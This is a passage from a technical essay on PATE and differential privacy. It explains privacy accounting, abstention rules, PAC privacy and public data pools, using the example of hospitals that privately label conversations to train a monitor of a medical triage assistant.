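For GNMax, the calculation starts with q, an upper bound on the probability that noise changes the winner. With two labels, q is the flip probability worked out earlier. If q is tiny, the aggregator almost always returns the leading label, as it would on any neighbouring dataset, so only the very rare wrong label could reveal much about a record. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* proves a bound on the privacy cost that approaches zero as q does. For close votes, this bound can exceed the worst-case cost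 λ/σ², so the accounting uses whichever is lower.

The table gives the theorem's results for 250 teachers and two labels, with σ = 40 and order 14. The worst-case privacy loss is 0.00875 per label.

| Votes | Probability of a flip | Cost of the label | Share of worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 0 | 0.0005% | 0.0000043 | 0.05% |
| 230 to 20 | 0.01% | 0.000066 | 0.8% |
| 200 to 50 | 0.4% | 0.0016 | 18% |
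| 150 to 100 | 19% | 0.00875 | 100% |

If all 1,000 of the overseer's conversations had votes of 230 to 20, the total ε would be about 0.7 instead of 6.0. If 100 of them instead split the hospitals 150 to 100, it would be about 1.8. At order 14, those 100 conversations would account for 94% of the summed privacy loss from the labels. An aggregator that did not answer them would avoid most of that loss, though checking whether the hospitals agree would add some privacy loss too.

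The reductions on real votes are smaller but still large. Papernot and colleagues reduced ε from about 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 labels on SVHN, and from about 5.80 to 2.04 for 100 labels on MNIST. At 8.19, the formal guarantee still rules out very little, so the analysis meaningfully strengthened it only on MNIST.

These papers showed the link between agreement and privacy in their experiments and bounds, but they didn't prove that more agreement always means less leakage. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues proved this for a different measure in *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020). They assume an attacker knows every record except one, and measure how much seeing the label can improve the attacker's chance of guessing any fact about that record. Their proof covers Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and many other kinds. In the tied vote that St Mary's decides, the label can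 multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most 1.014. If the other 249 hospitals agree, that maximum is about 1.000001.

Agreement may be hardest to get when the overseer most needs labels. After an update, the assistant may make mistakes that few hospitals have seen before. Teachers trained on older records might then disagree, and each label would carry the full privacy cost. A unanimous vote has a low privacy cost even when all the teachers are wrong, because the cost doesn't depend on whether the label is correct.

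### The cost is itself private

Anyone who sees the data-dependent ε learns something about the votes. In the setting of the table, ε is 0.0000043 for a 250-to-0 vote and 0.0000050 for a 249-to-1 vote. If the aggregator published the exact value, the overseer could tell that one hospital had disagreed, which is the sort of fact the noise is meant to hide.

The same problem affects the decision to stop. If the teachers stop answering when the data-dependent total reaches a limit, the moment they stop depends on how they voted. Zhu and colleagues note that it is hard to know in advance how many queries the teachers will be able to answer, so the overseer also can't plan for when they will stop.

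The data-dependent ε also differs from an ordinary ε in that it describes only the hospitals' actual dataset and its neighbours. It can be an accurate account of what the labels have revealed so far, but the hospitals can't promise it to patients before the teachers have voted.

The hospitals could publish the worst-case ε, which depends only on the number of labels, the noise and δ. If they want the published ε to reflect the teachers' agreement, they can add noise to the data-dependent ε before publishing it, but it is hard to decide how much. In principle, one hospital could change its vote on every conversation and shift the total a great deal, so noise that covered every possible case would be much larger than the total itself. Noise based only on the actual votes could be much smaller, but the amount of noise would reveal something about the votes.

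Smooth sensitivity, a technique from Nissim and colleagues' work on sample and aggregate, is a compromise. It considers how much one teacher could change the cost given the actual votes, and also how much one could change it if a few other teachers had voted differently. The further a case is from the actual votes, the less it counts:

S = max over d ≥ 0 of e^(−βd) · (the largest change one teacher could cause after up to d other changes).

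β sets how quickly the discount grows with distance. Because of this discount, S differs by at most a factor of e^β between neighbouring datasets, so noise proportional to S reveals little about the data. If most votes are lopsided, S is small, because many teachers would have to change their votes before any one teacher could have much effect.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* works through an example with 250 teachers on MNIST. The student submits 640 images and receives about 283 labels, at a total cost of 1.18 at order 14. This converts to ε = 2.00. S averages 0.062, and the researchers multiply it by 6.23 to get noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. Publishing the noisy number costs another 0.52, so the published ε is 2.52 on average. (The paper divides by 14 in this conversion, although its own theorem divides by λ − 1, or 13. That would give 2.59.)

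| Dataset | ε calculated from the votes | Average published ε | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| SVHN | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Census income | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |

Publication raises ε by between 10% and 26% on average. The researchers report an overhead of under 50%, which matches the table if one standard deviation of noise is included. They call these results somewhat optimistic because they tuned some settings with a full view of the private data. For real use, they offer rules of thumb that don't require looking at the data.

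The published privacy cost is harder to interpret than an ordinary ε because it is a random draw and may be lower than the real cost. Readers can't tell how much lower it may be, because the standard deviation of the draw also depends on the teachers' votes. The aggregator would need a further privacy analysis before publishing that standard deviation.

The best-known PATE results, totals of 2.04 for MNIST and 8.19 for SVHN, leave out this step. Papernot and colleagues state that these are exact values without noise, and estimate that the noise needed to publish them safely would have a scale below 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. An overseer who quotes 2.04 as the privacy loss of a PATE monitor is using an exact figure that the hospitals in the example couldn't safely release.

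### PAC privacy

Another way to benefit from agreement is to change the definition of privacy. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines privacy by how hard it is for an attacker to work out the private data from an output. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The definition depends on a distribution 𝒟, from which the private data X are assumed to come, and a rule ρ for what counts as a successful attack, such as correctly saying whether a particular patient's record was used. A procedure M is (δ, ρ, 𝒟)-PAC private if no attacker who knows 𝒟 and M and sees M(X) can succeed with probability 1 − δ or more. This δ is a lower bound on the attacker's chance of failure, so unlike the δ in differential privacy, it should be large.

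The amount of noise needed depends on how much the output varies across datasets drawn from 𝒟. The data holder can measure this by simulation, without working out the worst case. If a model gives nearly the same answer whichever dataset it learned from, the answer needs very little noise.

Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to a long series of predictions. They created 128 overlapping subsets of the training data, with each record in exactly half of them, and trained a model on each subset. They chose one subset at random to be the secret.

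1. All 128 models answer, and the method measures how much they disagree.
2. It adds noise to the answer of the model trained on the secret subset. The more the models disagree, the more noise it adds.
3. It releases the label with the highest noisy score.
4. It calculates what an ideal attacker would now believe about which subset is the secret, and uses that belief to set the noise for the next query.

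The last step deals with users who choose their queries to extract as much information as possible. The method measures leakage as mutual information, the average amount that the answers reveal about the secret. When the method accounts for the attacker's belief, the total leakage is at most the sum of the limits set for each query. Earlier results for this setting either gave a bound that grew with the square of the number of queries or needed as much noise as differential privacy.

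After a million queries on CIFAR10 at the tightest setting, an attacker trying to tell whether a record was in the secret subset would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The answers were 87.79% accurate, against 95.80% without noise. The method also labelled 210,000 public images for a student, with the attacker's success limited to 50.49%. GNMax could not produce nearly as many useful labels from 250 teachers under a strong worst-case guarantee, but this comparison leaves out any data-dependent reductions in GNMax's privacy loss.

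The results for text are less encouraging. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 85.13% without noise to 69.10% at the tightest privacy setting. The models disagreed more often about reviews, so their answers needed more noise. Film reviews are probably closer to patient conversations than small photographs are.

Zhu and colleagues say that the limit of 51.08% matches the one from differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The match covers only one attack, in which half the records were left out at random, so the attacker starts with an even chance of being right. The two guarantees still differ, because differential privacy limits what an output adds to an attacker's knowledge whatever the attacker already knows and whatever the data look like, while PAC privacy depends on the assumed distribution of the data. Xiao and Devadas show that differential privacy can imply PAC privacy, given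 assumptions about the attacker's prior knowledge, but that the reverse doesn't hold in general.

Mutual information is also an average, so a low total can include a rare but severe leak. The budget for those million queries would in principle allow a procedure that revealed the secret subset about once in 21,000 runs and otherwise released nothing. The tested method doesn't behave like this, but a patient can't tell that from the total alone. Differential privacy also allows for complete failure, but the allowance is a separate parameter, its own δ.

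PAC privacy does have the advantage of being easier to understand. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) notes that it gives a concrete limit on an attacker's success at any chosen goal, including reconstructing a record or identifying several patients at once. A hospital could explain "right at most 51% of the time" to patients more easily than ε = 0.04. But when Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani adapted the method to language models in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), they found that even a strong limit on inference doesn't stop a model from repeating private text.

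The method would suit a chatbot provider better than the hospitals, because training models on overlapping subsets of the records requires one party to hold them all. The hospitals could perhaps keep their own teachers and let the aggregator count the votes of a secretly chosen 125 of the 250, adding noise based on how much the result varies between possible choices. That would avoid pooling any records, but it is untested, and each label would use votes from only half the hospitals.

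## Answering only when the teachers agree

In the earlier example, the hospitals split 150 to 100 on 100 of the 1,000 conversations, and labeling those 100 caused almost all of the privacy loss. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* describes an aggregator that can refuse to label such conversations. The aggregator's rule, Confident-GNMax, has a consensus threshold T and two noise levels, σ₁ and σ₂. For each conversation, the aggregator does the following.

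1. It takes the highest vote count and adds noise drawn from N(0, σ₁²).
2. If the result is below T, it abstains. The overseer gets no label, and the student never trains on that conversation.
3. If the result is T or more, it goes back to the original counts, adds fresh noise from N(0, σ₂²) to each, and releases the label with the highest noisy count.

The last step is the ordinary GNMax vote. For MNIST, with 250 teachers, the researchers used T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40.

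The check uses some of the privacy budget even when the aggregator abstains, because an abstention also depends on the votes. Suppose 199 hospitals have voted "safe", 50 have voted "unsafe", and only St Mary's has yet to vote. If the check had no noise, the aggregator would answer if St Mary's voted "safe" and abstain if it voted "unsafe", so even an abstention would reveal its vote.

One teacher can move the highest count by at most one, so a check has a privacy loss of λ/(2σ₁²) at order λ. With σ₁ = 150 and order 14, that is 0.00031, or about 1/28 of the worst-case loss from a vote with σ₂ = 40. The researchers make σ₁ large because the aggregator checks every conversation and can't yet count on the smaller privacy loss that comes with agreement. Even so, the checks used between a third and a half of the privacy budget in some of the experiments.

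The paper suggests setting T at 0.6 to 0.8 times the number of teachers, which would be 150 to 200 hospitals. The aim is to refuse most conversations on which the leading label has less than half the votes, since answering these often adds a lot to the privacy loss, while still answering enough of the others. With only two labels, the leading one always has at least half the votes, so the hospitals would need a threshold well above 125 to screen out close votes.

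The researchers' settings often break this rule. On Glyph they set T at 1,000 for 5,000 teachers, which makes some sense because 1,000 votes can be a clear lead when there are 150 possible labels. On SVHN and the census data they set T at 300 with only 250 teachers. Even a unanimous vote then passes only if the noise adds at least 50 votes, which happens 40% of the time with σ₁ = 200.

### A blunt check for 250 hospitals

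A count n passes the check with probability Φ((n − T)/σ₁). The table applies this formula to a strong consensus (230 of 250 teachers, or 4,500 of 5,000) and a weak one (130 of 250, or 2,500 of 5,000). The last column is the worst-case ε for 1,000 checks alone, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Teachers | T | σ₁ | Strong consensus passes | Weak consensus passes | ε for 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 200 | 150 | 58% | 32% | 1.0 |
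| 250 | 200 | 50 | 73% | 8% | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 75% | 25% | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 37% | 5% | 0.10 |

With the MNIST settings, the aggregator refuses 42% of the conversations on which 230 hospitals agree and answers 32% of those on which they are almost tied. Reducing the noise makes the check more reliable but triples its ε. An ensemble of 5,000 teachers gets a more reliable check with a tenth of the ε, because its σ₁ can be ten times as large and still be smaller relative to the number of votes.

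The last two rows are settings that the researchers compared on 25,000 Glyph images. The moderate check, with T = 3,500, let through many images on which only 50% to 70% of the teachers agreed, but it removed most of those that would have caused a large privacy loss. The aggressive check, with T = 5,000, removed nearly all the images with poor consensus, along with many that had strong consensus and would have caused almost no privacy loss. By the formula, a strong consensus is three times as likely as a weak one to pass the moderate check, and nearly eight times as likely to pass the aggressive one. To get the same number of labels, an overseer would need about twice as many conversations in the public pool with the aggressive check as with the moderate one.

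For the hospitals, the check may not reduce the privacy loss. Suppose again that 900 conversations have votes of 230 to 20 and 100 have contested votes of 150 to 100. With the MNIST settings, about 558 conversations pass the check, including 37 of the contested ones. At order 14, the checks and labels together have a privacy loss of 0.67. If the overseer had picked 558 conversations at random without the check, the loss would have been 0.52. The check would reduce the loss only if more than about 22% of the conversations were contested. It does improve the labels slightly, by reducing the contested share from 10% to 6.6%.

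Other methods don't use privacy budget on every check. The sparse vector technique uses it for only one of a check's two outcomes. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* found no benefit from the technique, because the aggregator answers a constant fraction of the queries. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proved strong guarantees for a version of PATE based on it, but found that plain Gaussian noise worked better on datasets of realistic size. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes newer accounting in which steps without an answer use no privacy budget. Such methods need large ensembles. For one of them, a formula in *Hot PATE* guarantees 1,000 answers at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ if the winning label leads by about 3,100 votes every time, which is 12 times the number of hospitals.

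### Skipping what the student already knows

Some conversations pass the check but teach the student nothing, because it would have labelled them correctly anyway. A second rule, Interactive-GNMax, takes the student's current predictions into account. The student first gives a probability p_j for each label. With M teachers, M·p_j is the number of votes that label j would get if the teachers voted in those proportions. The aggregator then checks whether

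max_j { n_j − M·p_j } + N(0, σ₁²) ≥ T.

If the teachers disagree with the student, the aggregator holds the usual noisy vote. If they don't, and the student is confident enough, the aggregator returns the student's prediction as the label. Otherwise it abstains. The student's predictions count as post-processing, so they add no privacy loss.

Suppose the student is 95% sure that some advice is safe, and 230 of the 250 hospitals agree. The largest difference is 7.5 votes. With T = 200 and σ₁ = 150, the aggregator holds a vote 10% of the time and otherwise confirms the student's answer. If the 230 hospitals say "unsafe" instead, the difference is 217.5 votes, and the aggregator holds a vote 55% of the time.

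In the other 45% of cases, the student receives its own wrong answer as a label. With so much noise, the order of the steps often fails to prevent this, although the paper says it does. Even with the settings the researchers used for 5,000 teachers, it would happen about a third of the time if the votes were split in the same proportions.

The rule also needs a lower threshold when there are only two labels. A student that can't tell which label is right gives each a probability of 50%, so even a unanimous vote differs from its prediction by only 125 votes. With T = 200, the aggregator would hold a vote on such a conversation 31% of the time, although a label would help the student a great deal. The paper recommends starting with Confident-GNMax and switching to the interactive rule once the student has gained some skill.

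### Results on four datasets

The researchers compared students trained with these rules against students trained with the original Laplace vote. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained directly on the private data.

| Dataset | Rule | Labels | ε | Student's accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
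| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Census income | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Census income | Confident | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

Confident-GNMax gave better accuracy at a lower ε on all four datasets. The improvement on SVHN is larger when the methods are compared at about the same ε. A student trained on 500 Laplace labels, at ε = 5.04, reached 82.7% accuracy, almost nine points below the Confident-GNMax student.

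The interactive result came from two rounds. In the first, Confident-GNMax answered about 3,400 of 6,000 queries at ε ≈ 0.59, which was enough to start training the student. The student then submitted 10,000 more queries under the interactive rule. The total privacy loss was lowest when the two rounds contributed about equally to it.

These comparisons change the noise, the check and the number of labels at once, so they don't isolate the effect of abstaining. The values of ε are also exact, and a version of the interactive result that is safe to publish would average about 1.00. The researchers found T, σ₁ and σ₂ by trying many combinations, but the hospitals would have to set T in advance or tune it on public data, since tuning it on their real votes would reveal something about those votes.

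On Glyph, even the best private student is almost seven points below the model trained without privacy. The researchers suggest two reasons. Some symbols are much rarer than others, so it takes more queries to collect enough labels for them. Also, at least 10% of the images are mislabelled, and the teachers tend to disagree about those.

### Cheap labels and useful labels

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* argues that privacy and accuracy go together in PATE, because labels on which the teachers agree reveal less about the private data and are more likely to be correct. The researchers also found that, with the same number of labels, students trained on private labels almost always did better than students trained on non-private ones.

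That is good evidence about average accuracy. But a student's average accuracy can rise even if the student does badly on the kinds of examples the teachers refused to label, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on those separately. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe refusal as a way to avoid wasting privacy budget on ambiguous queries. For an overseer, labelling ambiguous advice might be the best use of the budget, because if nearly every hospital can see that some advice is dangerous, the overseer's own clinicians can probably see it too, without private records. Teachers may also refuse more often for some groups than for others. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) found that 250 teachers trained on census data agreed less about people with doctorates, who were about 1% of the dataset.

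In an example from Liu and colleagues, three kinds of classifier label four cases. Each kind is right on the first case and on one of the other three, a different one for each kind. Every classifier is therefore right half the time, but the majority is right only on the first case, because two kinds outvote the third on each of the others. An aggregator that answered only when all the classifiers agreed would never be wrong, but would leave three of the four cases unlabeled. The noisy check improves accuracy much less. If the 250 hospitals were divided equally among the three kinds, the MNIST settings would raise the accuracy of the labels from 30% to 38%.

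Liu and colleagues also tested a rule that is close to the opposite of Confident-GNMax. Their student uses active learning and requests labels only for examples near its decision boundary, where it is least sure. On three datasets with two labels each, they compared it with a student that had the whole public pool labelled at the same ε. The active student did better in eight of nine comparisons, although one of the eight was practically a tie. The largest gain was at ε = 0.5, where accuracy on one dataset rose from 63.6% to 73.9%.

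This doesn't prove that borderline examples are the best ones to label. The active student could request labels for at most 30% of the pool, so each label needed less noise, and the experiment didn't compare this with labeling a random 30%. The two papers also calculate privacy loss differently. In a worst-case calculation like that of Liu and colleagues, a contested label adds the same privacy loss as any other, so it makes sense to choose the most informative examples. In the data-dependent analysis, a 150–100 vote adds about 130 times as much privacy loss as a 230–20 vote, so a contested label would have to be extremely informative to justify the extra loss.

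The ideal query is probably one on which the student is unsure and the teachers agree, and Interactive-GNMax is designed to find such queries. Liu and colleagues do not settle how much the examples that confuse a student overlap with those that divide the teachers. If the overlap is large, few ideal queries will exist.

### Sending refused conversations to people

An abstention is weak evidence that advice is safe, but it could be a reason to ask a person. The overseer can show the conversation to a clinician without further privacy loss to the hospitals, because the conversation comes from the public pool.

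With 250 hospitals, the aggregator would refuse to label about 442 of the 1,000 conversations in the example, and those would go to the reviewers. In 379 of them, 230 hospitals agreed and the noise alone caused the refusal. Of the 100 contested conversations, 37 would get a label without any review. The overseer therefore can't rely on refusals to identify the hard cases.

Resubmitting the refused conversations would make this worse. Only the noise would change, not the hospitals' votes, so a 130–120 vote would have a 69% chance of passing within three attempts, and each attempt would use another check. Cohen and colleagues suggest rewording a request so that more teachers can agree on the answer. Here, the overseer could ask whether the advice understated the urgency, which is a narrower question than whether it was safe. This would also use another check, but the hospitals might agree more.

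Reviewers' access to the records is a harder problem. A clinician who reads only the conversation doesn't know what happened to similar patients, which is the evidence that makes the hospitals' votes valuable. A clinician inside a hospital may be authorised to look that up, but the clinician's label could then depend on a single patient's record. Since the label has no added noise, the published ε wouldn't cover it. The hospitals would have to treat such labels as a separate disclosure, with its own legal basis and limits on who sees them.

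The reviewers may also be no better than the teachers at the cases they receive. Confident-GNMax considers only how much the teachers agree, and if the hospitals are split because the medical evidence is unclear, clinicians may be split too. Research on learning to defer, in which a model learns when to pass a case to a human expert, also considers the expert's decisions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, which built those decisions into the objective that the model is trained on. Finding out where clinicians do better than the teachers would require their judgments on many conversations. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that most research on deferral doesn't limit how many such judgments the training can use, but an overseer would have to limit them because clinicians' time is expensive.

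Once in use, the monitor could also refer doubtful conversations to people with no loss of privacy. But a private model may be bad at recognising its own mistakes. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) studied this in models trained with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training instead of to votes. In a small artificial example with one unusual data point, stronger privacy made the model more confident in its wrong answer about that point. The paper also measured what share of images a private model could label while matching the accuracy of a non-private model that labelled everything. With the best method on SVHN, the share was 78% at ε = 7 and 59% at ε = 1. On CIFAR10 at ε = 1, it was 4%. Students trained by PATE may behave differently, since they learn from ordinary labels with no noise added during training.

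### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

The 0.6-to-0.8 rule for T balances privacy against the number of labels, but does not account for the harm of a wrong label. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) contains a simple rule that does. If a mistake has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of c, it is best to abstain whenever the most likely label has a probability of 1 − c or less. For example, if the penalty for a clinician's review is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the aggregator should answer only when the most likely label has a probability above 90%.

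That rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an overseer would usually consider it much worse to call dangerous advice safe than to flag harmless advice. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a review, 2 to a false alarm and 50 to a missed harm. If p is the probability that the advice is unsafe, the expected loss is 50p for the label "safe" and 2(1 − p) for the label "unsafe". The label "safe" has a lower expected loss than a review only if p is below 2%, and the label "unsafe" only if p is above 50%. Advice with p between those values should go to a reviewer.

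Confident-GNMax can't follow this policy, because it applies the same threshold to whichever label leads. Raising T to protect against missed harms would also discard many correct warnings. If p were the share of hospitals voting "unsafe", a limit of 2% would allow at most five such votes, but with noise of standard deviation 150, the mechanism can't reliably distinguish five votes from 50. The share of votes isn't really a probability either, since many hospitals can be wrong for the same reason.

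With two labels, the aggregator could instead add noise to just the number of "unsafe" votes. It would return "safe" if the result was 25 or less, return "unsafe" if it was 125 or more, and otherwise send the conversation to reviewers. One teacher can change this count by at most one, so noise with a standard deviation of 28.3 gives the same worst-case privacy guarantee as a GNMax vote with σ = 40. The table compares how often each method would label a conversation "safe", using the MNIST settings for Confident-GNMax.

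| Votes, safe to unsafe | Confident-GNMax | Single noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 230 to 20 | 58% | 57% |
| 150 to 100 | 30% | 0.4% |
| 130 to 120 | 18% | 0.04% |

The single count approves about as many of the clearly safe conversations and almost none of the contested ones. This design follows from the standard formula for Gaussian noise, but apparently no one has tested it as a way to run PATE. It also uses much more of the privacy budget. Even when the hospitals mostly agree, a count near the limit of 25 has an unpredictable result, so agreement no longer reduces the privacy loss by much. The worst-case ε is 1.8 for 100 conversations and 6.0 for 1,000, so the overseer could reasonably use the single count only for a small set of conversations in which a missed harm would be especially serious.

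## Training the student, and its accuracy on medical records

The overseer could in principle use the hospitals' votes as the monitor, sending each new conversation to the hospitals and getting back a label. But every answer uses some of the privacy budget. With σ = 40, the worst-case ε reaches 23 after 10,000 answers, and a busy assistant might need that many in a day. Papernot and colleagues therefore ask for a fixed number of labels and train a student on them. The total ε stops growing when the labelling ends, and the overseer can then publish the student or run it on any number of conversations without showing them to the hospitals.

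The student has to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand labels, some of them wrong, and from a public pool that may not resemble real conversations.

### Learning from 100 labels

Papernot and colleagues had the most success with semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones. Their student is half of a generative adversarial network, a pair of models that compete during training. The other half, the generator, makes fake images. The student learns to put each labelled image in its correct class, each unlabelled image in any of the ten digit classes, and each fake in an eleventh class. The unlabelled images teach the student what digits look like in general, so it needs only a few labels to learn which digit is which.

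On MNIST, the student had 9,000 images, and the teachers labelled 100 of them. The student reached 98.00% accuracy at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.18% for a model trained on all the private data. With 1,000 labels, ε rose to 8.03 but accuracy rose only to 98.10%, which is one more correct image in a test set of 1,000. Extra labels helped much more on SVHN, where going from 500 to 1,000 raised accuracy from 82.72% to 90.66%. An overseer can't easily tell in advance how many labels a monitor will need.

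The best student on each dataset was more accurate than the noisy votes it learned from, by about five percentage points on MNIST and three on SVHN. This is probably because images of the same digit form natural groups, so a few wrong labels within a group do little harm. Unsafe advice may not form such a group, because two conversations about chest pain can be almost identical except that the assistant tells one patient to call an ambulance and the other to see a doctor in the morning. Papernot and colleagues warn that the student may not learn as well from data such as medical records, whose categories weren't designed to be easy to tell apart.

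They also shuffled the MNIST images so that the labelled ones included about ten examples of each digit. If 1% of conversations contain unsafe advice, a random sample of 100 to label would include about one unsafe example.

The overseer can get more from each label by carefully choosing which conversations to label. When Papernot and colleagues had the teachers label the images that the student classified with the least confidence, the student was 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than with the same number of arbitrary images. They also tried giving the student the teachers' full distribution of votes, but the gain was too small to justify the extra privacy loss.

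### Where the public pool could come from

In all of these experiments, the "public" examples came from the same dataset as the private ones. Papernot and colleagues set aside part of each benchmark's test set and treated it as public. An overseer can't do this, because conversations from the same source as the private records are private too. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) describe the same problem with public pretraining data in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*. The more closely the public data resemble the private data, the better the model is likely to be, and the harder it is to believe that the public data aren't sensitive.

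The best evidence that a pool from elsewhere can work comes from cancer care. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024) used 37,274 imaging reports and 39,191 oncologists' notes from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. They trained teachers on the documents of 80% of the patients and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The teachers then labelled documents from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified collection of records from another hospital, and students learned from those labels. At a third hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, the students' AUROC was above 0.90 for every outcome they were trained to detect, such as whether the cancer had progressed. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A student that predicted survival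 from imaging reports did as well as its teacher at both Dana-Farber and Memorial Sloan Kettering.

On measures that give more weight to rare outcomes, the student models for imaging reports transferred better than those for oncologists' notes. Kehl and colleagues suggest that this is partly because MIMIC-IV has imaging reports much like Dana-Farber's, whereas they had to use discharge summaries in place of oncologists' notes.

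The students also gained something from private records that they could not get from a general model. When the language model Llama-3-70B labelled 20,000 MIMIC-IV documents in place of the Dana-Farber teachers, the students trained on those labels mostly did worse. One scored 0.48 at telling whether an oncologist's note described any cancer, which is no better than guessing.

The study used one teacher per task and no noise, so it provides no differential privacy, although Kehl and colleagues name PATE as a natural extension. They tested an attack designed to detect whether a note was in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.71 against a teacher that they had deliberately overfitted to 100 notes. Against that teacher's student it was 0.55, but the student had failed to learn and gave every document the same score, so the result is little evidence of how much a useful student would leak.

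MIMIC-IV isn't fully public, since only credentialed researchers can get it. It contains hospital documents rather than the conversations with a particular triage assistant that the overseer needs. There are at least three other possible sources.

Some patients may agree to let the overseer use their conversations. If 1% of conversations contain unsafe advice, the overseer would need about 10,000 volunteers to get 100 unsafe examples. The hospitals could instead approach patients they know the assistant harmed, but being in the pool would then reveal that a patient was harmed, so patients would have to agree to that too. Patients who died can't volunteer, and their cases may be the most important. If volunteers also share their outcomes, the overseer gets labels without a vote, though it might do better to save those cases for testing the monitor.

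Clinicians or a language model could write synthetic conversations, but the pool would then contain only the kinds of mistake they came up with. In *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*, Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam (2026) had to invent clinical notes because nobody could share the real ones. A program wrote each note from the patient's diagnosis, medication and other recorded fields. Such notes can test whether a model reads text correctly, but they contain no facts about the patient beyond those fields.

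A model trained on the private records could write more realistic conversations, but training it would use part of the privacy budget, and the quality might be poor. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies. In one that generated artificial health records, the AUROC fell from 0.80 without privacy to 0.66 at ε = 1, and was only 0.68 at ε = 10.

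Logs of conversations with an earlier version of the assistant may be available, perhaps from a trial whose participants gave consent. The patients in these logs are real, but the mistakes are the earlier version's rather than the current one's. The overseer could replay the patients' messages to the current version, but once that version asked a different question, the patient's recorded reply would no longer fit.

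If the pool doesn't match real conversations, the monitor can miss patterns that appear in the hospitals' records. Suppose that actors playing patients always mention chest pain in their first message, while real patients often mention it in passing after describing a bad back. The teachers, trained on real cases, might recognise the danger in a conversation of the second kind, but the pool contains none for them to label. The student therefore never learns the pattern, and its accuracy on the rest of the pool doesn't reveal the problem. The teachers may also disagree about conversations unlike any in the records, which makes the labels less reliable and increases the privacy loss.

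### The diabetes test

Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on one medical dataset, the records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. The task was to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They divided 34,104 training records among 250 teachers, or about 136 each. Every teacher was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The teachers labelled 500 records, which were then used to train a student forest. On 6,352 other records, the student was 93.94% accurate at ε = 1.44 and δ = 10⁻⁵, while a model trained without privacy protection was 93.81% accurate.

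Taken at face value, the results show no loss of accuracy from privacy protection. The student's lead of 0.13 percentage points is about eight records, well within chance. But both accuracy figures look surprisingly high next to later work on the same data. *Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission in Patients With Diabetes Using Machine Learning* (Emi-Johnson and Nkrumah, 2025) compared four kinds of model, the best of which had an AUROC of only 0.667. Its random forest was 89% accurate but identified only four or five of the 2,285 patients who returned within 30 days. About 89% of the patients in the test set didn't return that soon, so a model that predicted "no early return" for everyone would have been just as accurate.

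Papernot and colleagues describe their dataset as balanced between the two outcomes, which would rule out that explanation, but the set can only have been balanced if many records appeared more than once. The full dataset has 101,766 hospital stays, and Patro and colleagues count 11,357 that led to an early return. A balanced set could therefore contain at most 22,714 different records, and this one had 46,806.

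The reported ε also implies that the teachers were close to unanimous on practically every record. Converting to an ordinary ε adds ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) to the privacy loss from the votes, and in this calculation λ − 1 was at most 8. With δ = 10⁻⁵, that term alone is 1.44, so the 500 votes added almost nothing. By the paper's theorem, even a single vote of 160 to 90 would have raised the total to 1.45.

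Forests trained on 136 records each would be unlikely to agree so consistently about an outcome this hard to predict, unless nearly all of them gave the same answer for nearly every patient. Most likely, the set was unbalanced and the teachers and the student mostly predicted "no early return". About 6% of the test records would then have to be early returns. That is lower than the 11% in the full dataset, or the 9% that *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) found after keeping one stay per patient, so the selection of records must also have changed the share of early returns. The number of early returns the student caught would settle the question, but Papernot and colleagues don't report it.

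The ε also applies to a single hospital stay, not to a patient. The 101,766 stays belong to 71,518 patients, and the paper doesn't describe any step to keep all of a patient's stays in one teacher's share. If the researchers did repeat records to balance the set, copies of a single stay could also have reached several teachers, which would make the real ε higher.

### Why accuracy says little about safety

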